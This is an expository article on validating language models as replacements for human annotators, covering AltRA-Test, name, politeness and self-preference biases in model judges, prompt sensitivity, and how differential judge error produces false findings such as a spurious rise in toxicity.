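The alternative annotator test requires each rater to have rated many of the same items as the others, but crowd workers often rate only a few. In one hate-speech dataset, 7,912 people labelled about six posts each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version for such data. All three creators of the earlier test worked on the new version.

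AltRA-Test compares small panels of ratings, and it doesn't matter who gave which rating:

1. Draw items at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. For each one, draw three human ratings. Make a copy of this panel in which the judge's rating replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels (R_h) and for all the mixed panels (R_m).
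4. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The last term in step 4 is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.72, the mixed panels' alpha may fall to 0.69. If the human panels' alpha is only 0.20, the mixed panels' alpha may fall to 0.12.

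Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct label for every item. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the simulated judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people, and about 1% of those that made more. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the better judges. Tasks with only two labels need more items, because even with 200 the test passed 82% of the better judges.

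They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when they reasoned before answering, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompting methods for each model. The task mattered more than the model. All 11 text models, including one with only 3 billion parameters, passed on the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed on the severity of hate speech, the persuasiveness of arguments or the intensity of loneliness. The failure on loneliness is the most worrying for anyone measuring feelings in text, because the human raters agreed closely (alpha 0.90).

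One dataset had correct answers to check the results against, though it consisted of images of objects and animals. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The two tests disagreed in 26 of 94 cases on the nine datasets to which both apply. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. The nine datasets have no correct answers to show which test was right, so a researcher should choose the test and the margin before seeing the results.

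### The case for replacement

There is good evidence that a model can replace a human rater in judging the sentiment of ordinary reviews. Both tests support this, with models from different years and several developers. A model that passes may even be better than another rater from the same pool. In 49 of the 71 passing combinations, agreement was higher in the mixed panels than in the human ones, which suggests that the model was closer to the raters' shared judgment than a typical rater was.

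Human raters are also inconsistent. In the US Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) notes that raters learn as they go, lose concentration and burn out. Averaging their ratings removes such errors only if there are many raters and the errors are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it. A model doesn't tire, but repeated runs have shown that it can make the same mistake every time.

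Cost is the most obvious argument for replacing human raters with a model, and both tests include it in their margins. But saving money on human raters can undermine the comparison. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers used language models to complete their tasks. If workers do this in a validation study, some of the "human" ratings come from a model, and the judge's agreement with people will look better than it is.

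### The case against replacement

A judge can pass the test more easily when the human raters agree poorly with one another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1. When alpha was below 0.05, the random judge passed in 62 to 92% of runs, because the human raters were close to random too. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a judge pass, and want researchers to report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

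The choice of human raters can change the result considerably. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. One explanation they offer, which they call speculative, is that models and non-experts both rely on surface features of a text. The experts and non-experts also rated different datasets, so differences between the tasks may account for part of the gap.

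JUDGE-BENCH also shows that a model's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 for whether a reply followed instructions, but −0.24 on one set of conversations rated for safety. Refusals explain some of the poor results on safety and toxicity, because the study replaced missing answers with random ones. But refusals were less of a problem on graded scales, and GPT-4o's correlations there still ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. Bavaresco and colleagues advise researchers to validate a judge against human ratings for each task before using it. The models they tested are now old, but the newer ones that Omar and colleagues tested also vary from task to task.

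Neither test can detect errors that the judge and the raters share. Bavaresco and colleagues likewise note that a judge may correlate with its raters because they have the same bias. Omar and colleagues simulated people and judges that tended to choose the same wrong label. The test still passed only 2% of the judges that made more errors than the people, so shared errors didn't help bad judges pass. However, a judge that passes may still repeat the raters' mistakes across thousands of texts.

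Replacing human raters with a model can also erase minority readings. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge in their test always returns the mean of all the raters' scores or, for labels, the majority label. If two readers in five find a remark contemptuous, this judge doesn't label it contemptuous. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from minority groups, or to items that a single rater flagged as a problem.

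Omar and colleagues ran the test on conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test drew ratings from everyone. When it drew them separately from each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. This is weak evidence that they misjudged that group's views, because they failed narrowly and a model tested 13 times may fail once by chance.

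A stricter version of AltRA-Test fails any judge that makes the panels noticeably more consistent, because such a judge hides real differences of opinion. This version needs far more data, though. With 300 items, it passed only 52% of simulated judges that were exactly as error-prone as the human raters.

### Ranking systems with an unreliable judge

A judge that can't replace a rater on single texts may still be able to rank systems. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech with three small models and three datasets, two in English and one in Spanish. On single posts, the models agreed poorly with the majority of three raters. Mistral Nemo reached a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34, and the other two models stayed below 0.05.

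They then created artificial classifiers of varying quality by randomly flipping a share of the human majority labels. They scored each classifier twice, once against the human labels and once against a judge's labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Nemo's tau was about 0.95 or higher on all three datasets. Llama 3.1's was between 0.79 and 0.93, even though its kappa was close to zero.

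These results are less impressive than they look, because random flipping makes the ranking easy. Suppose a judge matches the human majority on a share a of the posts. A classifier with a share p of its labels flipped will then match the judge on a share

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

If a is above one half, this falls steadily as p rises. With enough posts, a judge that is right 55% of the time would rank these classifiers perfectly by accuracy. Piot and colleagues used F1, for which the formula is more complicated but the pattern is similar. DeepSeek's tau was 0.89 on the dataset where its kappa was 0.04, 0.42 where kappa was 0.005, and −0.75 where kappa was slightly negative.

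Real classifiers make different kinds of errors, and a judge may share some of them. The majority vote of the three models missed 36% of the hateful posts about Jewish people but only 11% of those about women. Such a judge would underrate a classifier that was unusually good at finding antisemitic posts. The same problem applies when a judge compares the sentiment of several chatbots' replies. Piot and colleagues recommend checking the judge's ranking against human labels on the dataset in question.

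### Checking labels without human ratings

Hansen proposes doing without human ratings when they are unreliable or too expensive. The idea comes from checking how well a statistical model fits its data. If a label captures a text, a language model should be able to use the label to write a similar text.

Suppose a judge labels a news passage "negative". A language model then writes many negative passages, and may be given the original's style and length. The researcher converts all the passages to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates the original's average similarity to the generated passages. The researcher then repeats this with generated passages in place of the original to find the range of averages to expect when the label is right. If the original's average is far below that range, the researcher rejects the label.

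The method has two testable preconditions. First, the judge must recover the label the model wrote a passage from, so that a passage written as "negative" gets the label "negative". Second, passages written from different labels must be clearly different. Otherwise, a generator that wrote positive passages whatever the label could make a wrong label look right. Hansen reports that larger and newer models meet these conditions more often.

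The method also assumes that each text has one true label, and that the label shapes the text enough to affect its similarity to other texts. Hansen accepts that every check would still succeed if the judge swapped positive and negative and the generator swapped them back, but considers this highly unlikely because the two errors would have to cancel exactly.

A shared misunderstanding of a label is easier to imagine than a complete swap. Suppose a model labels polite complaints "neutral" as the judge and writes polite complaints as the generator when asked for neutral passages. The new passages resemble the originals, the judge recovers the label, and passages written as "positive" or "negative" still look different. The label passes every check, although most people would call the complaints negative. The method can therefore detect a judge that uses its labels inconsistently, but only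 human ratings can show whether people would use the labels in the same way.

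## What biases a model's sentiment scores

Agreement with human raters shows how far a judge's scores are from theirs, but not why they differ. To find the cause, researchers usually change one feature of the text or prompt that should not affect the score, keep everything else the same, and check whether the scores shift systematically. This section calls such a shift a bias. It can come from a name in the text, polite wording, the model that wrote the text, or the instructions in the prompt.

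### Names

The simplest test for bias is a name swap. The researcher puts different names into a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" and asks the model for the sentiment towards X each time. The answer should stay the same because only the name changes.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from across the political spectrum into 450 sentences from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative. Seven models labelled the sentiment of every sentence with each name inserted, in six languages, for nearly 25 million labels in total. Each sentence had to make sense for any politician, so the researchers excluded sentences with details such as "US President" and wrote a male and a female version of the rest.

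They measured inconsistency with entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k)

where p(k) is the share of names for which the model gave the label k. Entropy is 0 if every name gets the same label. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.47 if a tenth of the names get a different label from the rest, and at most 1.58 with three labels. The average over all sentences was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language.

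Entropy doesn't show which politicians a model favours, so Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average sentiment across political camps. The models gave politicians of the left, centre-left and centre more positive labels than average, and those of the right and far right more negative ones. The gap was wider in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. It was also wider for larger models, although they labelled the sentences more accurately. A researcher who picks the model that agrees best with human raters may therefore also pick the most politically biased one.

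However, a name hints at gender, age and nationality as well as politics, and any of these could have caused the gap. As a control, GPT-4 generated a fictional name for each politician to match their gender, birth year and country. With these names, the differences between political camps largely disappeared, the labels became more consistent, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The models had evidently reacted mainly to who the politicians were. Small differences remained. Women's names averaged 0.03 above the mean and men's 0.01 below it, and Russian and other non-Western names also tended to score lower.

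### The 2026 audit

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) extended the test to 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. Sixteen models performed four tasks for each type of name, in English, Russian and Chinese. One task was always to judge sentiment towards the named target, and the others included judging a politician's leadership, a country's diplomatic credibility and a company's financial risk. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, each with enough evidence to determine the correct label whatever the name. In one, a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, so the correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

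Artificial sentences might not trigger the same biases as real ones, so the researchers repeated the test with real news, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the biases for individual names in the artificial texts correlated with those in the real texts at 0.74 to 0.98.

The political pattern was the same as in 2025. Among politicians, Donald Trump had the lowest average score (−0.87) and Jacinda Ardern the highest (+0.55). Western countries averaged +0.28 and countries in the Global South −0.05. Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Among companies, Google had the highest score (+0.82) and the Venezuelan state oil company PDVSA the lowest (−0.59).

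These numbers are not scale points. For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues standardised the scores across all names:

δ = (score with this name − mean over all names) / standard deviation over all names

They then averaged δ over the sentences. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the effect, so a model whose scores move by a hundredth of a point can have the same δ as one whose scores move by a whole point. The average is far from zero only if a name consistently shifts the score in the same direction. If the direction were random, an average over 1,000 sentences would rarely be more than 0.06 from zero. A value of −0.87 is strong evidence that Trump's name consistently lowers the score, but it doesn't show by how much.

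The standardisation also affects two of the audit's comparisons. The average distance from zero was greater for larger models than for smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076) and greater in English than in Chinese or Russian (0.20 against 0.09). Strictly, this means the effects of names were more consistent, not that they were bigger. But the 2025 study found the same two patterns without standardising its scores this way, so larger models probably do have a stronger bias.

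Chinese and Russian names scored lower when the models were prompted in those countries' own languages than in English. The question asked affected scores more than the language did. Israel averaged +0.15 on three of the tasks but −0.43 when the models judged whether a country had broken international law. A model that treats a set of names evenly on one question may therefore treat them unevenly on another.

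The audit covered only models with downloadable weights, so it did not measure the bias in the leading closed models. General improvements in models don't seem to be enough to remove the bias, since newer-generation Qwen models had a slightly larger bias than older ones of the same size.

### Masking the name

In an earlier form of the test, *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) compares seven models' scores for the same passages with and without the company's name in the prompt. The models rated about 10,000 passages from Japanese earnings reports on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). The bias is the score with the name minus the score without it.

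Naming the company changed GPT-4o's score for 18% of the passages, nearly always by one point. It raised the score for 13% and lowered it for 5%, an average change of +0.08. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell more often than it rose (16% of passages against 3%), an average change of −0.14. GPT-3.5's score changed most often, for 33% of the passages, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out.

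Some of these changes may be variation between runs, which Nakagawa and colleagues didn't measure. Scoring each version several times would separate that variation from the effect of the name. Masking also combines the effect of naming a particular company with the effect of naming any company. Subtracting the average change across all companies leaves the effect specific to each one, which swapping company names measures directly.

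Masking can also fail to hide the company's identity. Nakagawa and colleagues' example passage, from a Nissan report, contains the words "the Nissan Group" and the company's worldwide sales. A model might recognise the company from the sales figure even if a researcher removed every mention of its name.

### When a name is legitimate context

Sometimes a reader needs to know about the person mentioned to understand the sentiment. "He is the Mozart of our accounts department" is praise only to someone who has heard of Mozart. "Another triumph for the prime minister" is probably sarcastic if the prime minister has just lost a vote. Replacing the person mentioned in either sentence would change what it expresses, so a change in the score would be correct.

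In a swap test, the name identifies the target, while the rest of the sentence supplies the praise or blame. The target's reputation is irrelevant if the researcher wants to know what the sentence expresses. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world instead of unfairness. But they chose sentences whose sentiment is clear without such knowledge, so a model whose answer changes with the name has given the name more weight than the rest of the sentence.

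When a sentence about a politician is ambiguous, using the politician's name can help a judge guess the label, but it can also distort comparisons between politicians. Suppose that 70% of the ambiguous sentences about one politician are negative, compared with 40% for another, and the rest are positive. A judge that guesses from the name would label all those about the first politician negative and all those about the second positive. With equally many sentences about each, it would be right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a judge that always guessed "negative". But its labels would show a difference of 100 percentage points between the two politicians when the real difference is 30.

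Human raters also know the names and may react to them the same way. To test this, a researcher can have raters and the judge score the same texts with real and with invented names, using different raters for each version. If only the judge's scores change, the judge has a bias that the raters don't share. If both change equally, the name may provide real context or trigger a shared prejudice, and the researcher has to read the texts to decide which.

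Replacing names before scoring is a simple remedy when the text itself contains the sentiment, but it removes legitimate context along with reputation. It also leaves the small score differences found in the control group between women's and men's names, and between Russian and Western ones.

### Polite, diplomatic and important-sounding words

People often soften bad news. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment by Yoon and colleagues. In the experiment, a speaker gives feedback on a performance whose true quality is known, from zero to three hearts, by choosing between phrases such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible". When giving negative feedback, people often chose the negated form. A judge that interpreted "wasn't terrible" literally would score the feedback as lukewarm, even though the speaker thought the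 performance was bad.

Politeness and sentiment are easy to confuse because they share many signs. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring how polite a request sounds, in which thanks, apologies and hedges count towards politeness and a complaining or blaming tone counts against it. A customer might write, "Thank you so much for your quick reply. I would be very grateful for a refund, as the second kettle has also stopped working." The message is polite but describes a bad experience, so a judge that adds up the pleasant words will score its sentiment too high.

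Diplomatic phrases and words that convey importance can probably mislead a judge in the same way. The passage about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan and the phrase "enormous contribution" in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues suggest this, but other features of those passages could also explain the scores.

Rewriting a statement in a different tone while keeping its content isolates the effect of wording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) did this with statements from a game in which players try to identify the "wolves" among them. A player's "you should vote to execute P2 today" became "vote to execute P2 today" in the blunt version and "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today" in the friendly one. Both versions kept the reason for the vote word for word.

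The researchers also had a model write five neutral paraphrases of each statement, changing the words but not the tone. They discarded any that changed fewer than 5% of the tokens and picked the one closest to the original, first in how common its words were, then in number of sentences and length.

Rewriting a text can change its sentiment score even when that isn't the purpose. *CLEAR* (2025) had language models rewrite argumentative texts for another purpose and measured the sentiment before and after. The sentiment became more negative in the English texts and much more positive in a set of German ones, though the sizes of the two changes can't be compared because the German scores were probabilities. If a researcher compared polite rewrites only with the originals, such a change would look like an effect of politeness, so the test also needs paraphrases that keep the politeness the same.

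Raters also have to score the rewrites, since a friendlier tone can make a text express a friendlier feeling. The bias is the part of the change that people don't share:

wording bias = (J_polite − J_neutral) − (H_polite − H_neutral)

where J and H are the average scores of the judge and the raters for each version. If politeness raises the judge's score by 1.2 points and the raters' by 0.4, the bias is 0.8 points. None of the studies above made this comparison for sentiment, so the typical size of the bias remains unknown.

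### Text from the judge's own model family

A judge may also favour text that it wrote itself (self-preference) or that a related model wrote (family preference). One possible cause is familiarity. *Play Favorites* cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, meaning text that a language model can predict more easily. A model's own wording is likely to be predictable to it, and models from one developer may share training data and style.

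Self-preference is harder to isolate than the effect of a name, because a researcher can't change who wrote a text without changing the text. A model may score its own texts above those of other models because they are better. It may also score them above human ratings because it scores every text higher than people do, so neither comparison is enough to show self-preference.

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, ran into both problems. OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on 90 answers by programming students. Three researchers and a language model then scored the feedback on five criteria, including appropriate conversational tone. The model scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did, but the researchers also found it better on average than the assistants' feedback, so some of its high marks were deserved.

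*Play Favorites* combines the two comparisons in a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + b · H + g · own + f · family

Here H is the average human score for the text. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. The constant a accounts for the judge's general generosity, and b · H accounts for real quality. The coefficients g and f measure self-preference and family preference. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, so the judge gives a text that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

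The researchers applied this to 5,364 responses from nine models, which also served as the judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the self-preference.

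Noise in the human scores can make the method exaggerate self-preference. If the human average has reliability R and the judge's own texts are truly better by D, the regression adds about b · (1 − R) · D to g, the self-preference estimate. Alpha among the raters averaged 0.28. If that is treated as the reliability of one rater, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.54, and the estimate could include nearly half of a real advantage. This error matters most for strong models such as GPT-4o.

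But noise probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also favoured its own texts, and the results were similar when scores from models of another family replaced the human ones. Alpha may also understate how reliable the ratings were, since most scores were high and all three raters agreed 81% of the time.

### A difference that wasn't significant

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* shows how hard it is to rule out a judge's preference for text from its own model family. GPT-5, the judge, scored submissions written with GPT models 0.18 points more generously than those written with Claude models (+0.33 against +0.15, p = 0.07), which is the direction family preference would predict.

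A p-value of 0.07 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if there were no real difference. It doesn't mean that there is no real difference. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.10 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.37, so the data are compatible both with no bias and with a bias twice as large as the estimate.

The sample was too small to be conclusive. If the true difference were 0.18 points, a study of this size would find a significant result less than half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2.4 times as many ratings. To show that a bias is negligible, a researcher needs to set a margin, as in a non-inferiority test, and collect enough ratings for the whole confidence interval to fall within it.

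The estimate also isn't small compared with what the judge was measuring. GPT-5 scored the GPT submissions about 0.3 points above the Claude ones, while people put them only about 0.1 points apart. The study's own conclusions are safe because it compared different descriptions and tiers of models, with both families equally represented in each. Any bias toward one family would not have balanced out in a study that compared GPT with Claude.

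Even a significant result wouldn't have proved family preference, because all the scores came from one GPT judge. Perhaps every judge rates the style of GPT models higher than people do. Having a Claude judge score the same submissions would help distinguish the two explanations. If it scored the Claude submissions too high instead, family preference would be the more likely cause.

All of these studies test judgments of quality, and comparable tests for sentiment seem to be missing. The results may not apply to sentiment, because a high valence score doesn't mean that a text is good. A judge has no obvious reason to find texts from its own model family more cheerful, though it might read their stock phrases differently from how people do. Researchers can't test this with the sentences that Vaugrante and Hagendorff used for sentiment, since Grok wrote all of them and none of the ten judges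 was a Grok model. The regression from *Play Favorites* would work for sentiment if researchers had several models write the texts, used the same models as judges, and replaced the human quality scores with human valence scores.

### Instructions in the prompt

The prompt can change the scores even when the texts stay the same. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this in *What's in a Prompt?* (2025) with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two other models on four tasks, including sentiment. They varied the prompt's length, whether it asked for a label or numbers, and whether it asked for an explanation. An earlier version, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), gives detailed results for the three older models on 2,210 film review texts with five sentiment labels.

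All three models were less accurate when asked for probabilities instead of a label. They had to assign a probability to each of the five labels, and the probabilities had to add up to 1. GPT-3.5 matched the human label on 46% of the texts when it gave a label and on 36% when it gave probabilities. Since these probabilities were not valence scores, the result is not evidence against asking for a score from 1 to 7.

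Short prompts, with about half as many words as the long ones, did slightly better on sentiment. GPT-3.5 rose from 39% with long prompts to 43% with short ones, and the other two models improved by a similar amount. The comparison is less clear for PaLM 2 because Atreja and colleagues counted only answers in the requested format. PaLM 2 gave a usable answer to 96% of the long prompts but only 74% of the short ones, so its two figures are based on partly different texts.

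The request for an explanation had the largest effect on GPT-3.5's labels:

| Label | Human labels | GPT-3.5, no explanation | GPT-3.5, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| Somewhat positive | 23% | 33% | 17% |
| Neutral | 18% | 20% | 54% |
| Somewhat negative | 29% | 26% | 20% |
| Very negative | 13% | 16% | 8% |

One model's accuracy fell from 46% to 36%, while that of the other two rose. The cause of the shift is unclear. If the labels are numbered from −2 to 2, the average hardly changes, from −0.15 to −0.16, but the standard deviation falls from 1.19 to 0.84. The request thus compressed the scores with almost no offset. The model also labeled a third fewer reviews negative, a change that tracking the average would miss.

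Newer models are much less sensitive to the prompt, at least on clear sentences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten recent models with four number scales and three prompt lengths, and compared each of the 120 combinations, or judges, with human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, changing only the prompt length moved a judge's average score by 0.05 points, compared with 0.06 for changing the scale and 0.08 for changing the model. Only 3% of such changes moved it by more than 0.2 points, although switching models could move it by up to 0.39.

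The same judges gave less stable scores for toxicity, which people also agreed on less. On a scale from −3 to 3, they overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that described each point reduced the problem. Sarcastic or mixed texts might make sentiment scores less stable too, but this test used short sentences and can't show that.

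No single model was best in every design. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but came eighth to tenth on the scale from 0 to 100. Averaging three judges based on different models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by 37%. Averaging helps when the models err in different directions but does little about a bias they share. The bias towards names appears to be shared, because Elbouanani and colleagues found in the 2026 audit that it kept the same direction across models and under all four versions of the prompt.

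## How judge bias creates or hides a finding

A judge's bias changes the result of a comparison only if it affects the two sides differently. Error that differs on average between the groups or conditions being compared is called differential error.

### A comparison of two groups

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of texts, A and B, such as posts by two political parties. The judge's score for a text is

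J = a + b · H + d · G + e

where H is the human score, G is 1 for texts in group B and 0 for texts in group A, and e is random noise that averages zero. The constant a is an offset, and a b below 1 means compression. The last constant, d, is how much more the judge gives a text from group B than a text from group A that people rate the same. Subtracting group A's average from group B's gives

measured gap = b · true gap + d

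As in the earlier example with group averages of 3 and 5, the offset cancels, compression shrinks the gap, and the noise averages out. Only d can create a gap or, when b is positive, reverse one, because compression just multiplies the true gap by b. The differential error is the measured gap minus the true one, (b − 1) · true gap + d, so compression contributes to it only when the groups really differ.

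A small d is almost invisible in a correlation. Suppose people find the two groups equally positive, the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the judge has no compression (b = 1). Without the bias, its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.90, which means that they have a variance of 1.5² / 0.9² = 2.78. Now let d be 0.3. With equally large groups, this adds d²/4 = 0.0225 to the variance, and the correlation falls to

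r = 1.5 / √(2.78 + 0.0225) = 0.896

No ordinary validation sample could detect that drop. With 200 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.87 to 0.92 with or without the drop.

The judge nevertheless reports a gap of 0.3 points that doesn't exist. With 500 texts per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.105, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 2.8. Anything above 1.96 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. More texts make the false result look more certain:

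| Texts per group | Typical z | Typical 95% interval for the gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | −0.16 to 0.76 | 25% |
| 500 | 2.8 | 0.09 to 0.51 | 81% |
| 2,000 | 5.7 | 0.20 to 0.40 | over 99% |

Adding texts reduces only the random error, so the interval narrows around b · true gap + d, which is 0.3 here, rather than around the true gap of zero. An unbiased judge would produce a significant result 5% of the time at any sample size.

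The choice of judge causes the same problem even if nobody knows the direction of its bias. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that ordinary confidence intervals ignore the variation from the choice of judge and prompt, which doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of items increased. In the two-group case, if d varies between plausible judges with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the usual 95% interval would contain the true gap about 84% of the time with 500 texts per group and 46% with 5,000.

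A judge can also hide a real difference. Suppose people rate group B 0.4 points higher than group A, and the judge has a b of 0.6 and a d of −0.24. The measured gap is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.24 = 0. The bias would barely change the judge's correlation with people, which would be 0.89 if it was 0.90 without the bias. A larger study would narrow the interval around zero, which would look like better evidence that the groups don't differ. If d were −0.4 instead, the measured gap would be −0.16, and the researcher would conclude that group A was more positive.

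Compression alone would have weakened the finding much less. It shrinks the spread of the scores as well as the gap between the groups, so with 500 texts per group, z would have fallen only from 4.2 with the human scores to 3.8 with the judge's.

The judge doesn't have to react to the groups themselves for d to differ from zero. It may react to a feature that is more common in one group. If texts with the feature get g points too many, and the feature appears in a share p_A of group A and p_B of group B, then

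d = g · (p_B − p_A)

For example, a judge that scores politely worded complaints 0.6 points too high would produce a d of 0.3 if 70% of one company's complaints were polite and 20% of another's.

### A false trend in toxicity

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a bias of this indirect kind in a study of toxicity, not sentiment. Earlier research had concluded that online discussions become more toxic as they get longer and deeper. Most of it relied on Perspective, a Google tool for scoring toxicity that shuts down at the end of 2026. Researchers will probably use language models for the next measurements, and Yue and Vance wanted to know whether the models' scores would show the same patterns.

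The main dataset contains 1.25 million comments from news sites, in about 271,000 reply threads. Crowd workers had labelled each comment without seeing the one it replied to. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all the comments, and six other models labelled at least a 5% sample.

The models tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

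This bias makes toxicity falsely appear to rise deeper in a thread, because people address one another more often there. Second-person words appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments at the start of a thread and in 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points per level according to Haiku's.

Haiku flagged non-toxic comments containing "you" 16.9 points more often than those without it, so the formula for d gives 0.169 × (61 − 23), or about 6 points. Haiku's false alarms would add about the same amount over six levels at the observed rate of 1.02 points per level.

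A larger sample made Haiku's false conclusion more likely, as in the two-group example. Yue and Vance drew samples of different sizes and tested in each whether toxicity rose, fell or did neither. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the crowd's labels in 70% of samples of 10,000 comments, 93% of samples of 20,000 and 100% of samples of 50,000.

### Rewriting "you"

Comments that address someone may differ from others in many ways. For example, they may be questions or disagreements. To test whether the pronoun itself was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced second-person pronouns with third-person ones in all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained them. This reduced the difference between Haiku's slope and the crowd's by 67%, from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. When they compared only comments from the same thread, the difference disappeared. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the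 edit removed 73% of the overall difference.

Two further experiments make it unlikely that the drop was mainly justified by remarks becoming less personal when "you" was changed to "they". In the first, Sonnet wrote two paraphrases of clearly non-toxic replies, one with "you" and one without, keeping the meaning, tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases with "you" and 18.1% of those without. In the second, Yue and Vance changed "they" to "you" in clearly non-toxic replies, which raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

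Two results make it less likely that the models noticed real toxicity that the crowd missed. The rise also appeared in Haiku's labels for comments that no rater had called toxic or insulting. A separate group of raters, who did see the comment being answered, also found no rise with depth.

Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false rise larger, and so did letting it reason at length before answering. Giving it eight labelled examples improved its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but added 0.29 points per level to the false rise. A researcher who chose the prompt by its agreement with people would therefore have chosen one with a larger false rise.

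Haiku also flagged "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party anyway.

### The three parts of a distorted slope

Yue and Vance prove that a judge's slope always splits exactly into three parts. With their terms rearranged to match the two-group formula, the result is

judge's slope = (TPR − FPR) · human slope + S_FP + S_TP

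The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. S_FP measures how much false positives increase with depth, and S_TP measures the same for true positives. TPR − FPR corresponds to b, and the other two terms together correspond to d.

Errors unrelated to depth affect only the first term. They shrink the slope towards zero but can't change its sign as long as the judge flags toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones. For Haiku, TPR − FPR was about 0.46, so this term was 0.46 × (−0.12) ≈ −0.06. False alarms contributed about +0.95 and correct flags about +0.04, so the three terms add up to the measured 0.93.

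In the paper's example, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. The judge finds 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at depth 0, and this error rate rises by one percentage point with each further level. Its kappa is 0.58, which would be acceptable in many studies, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant.

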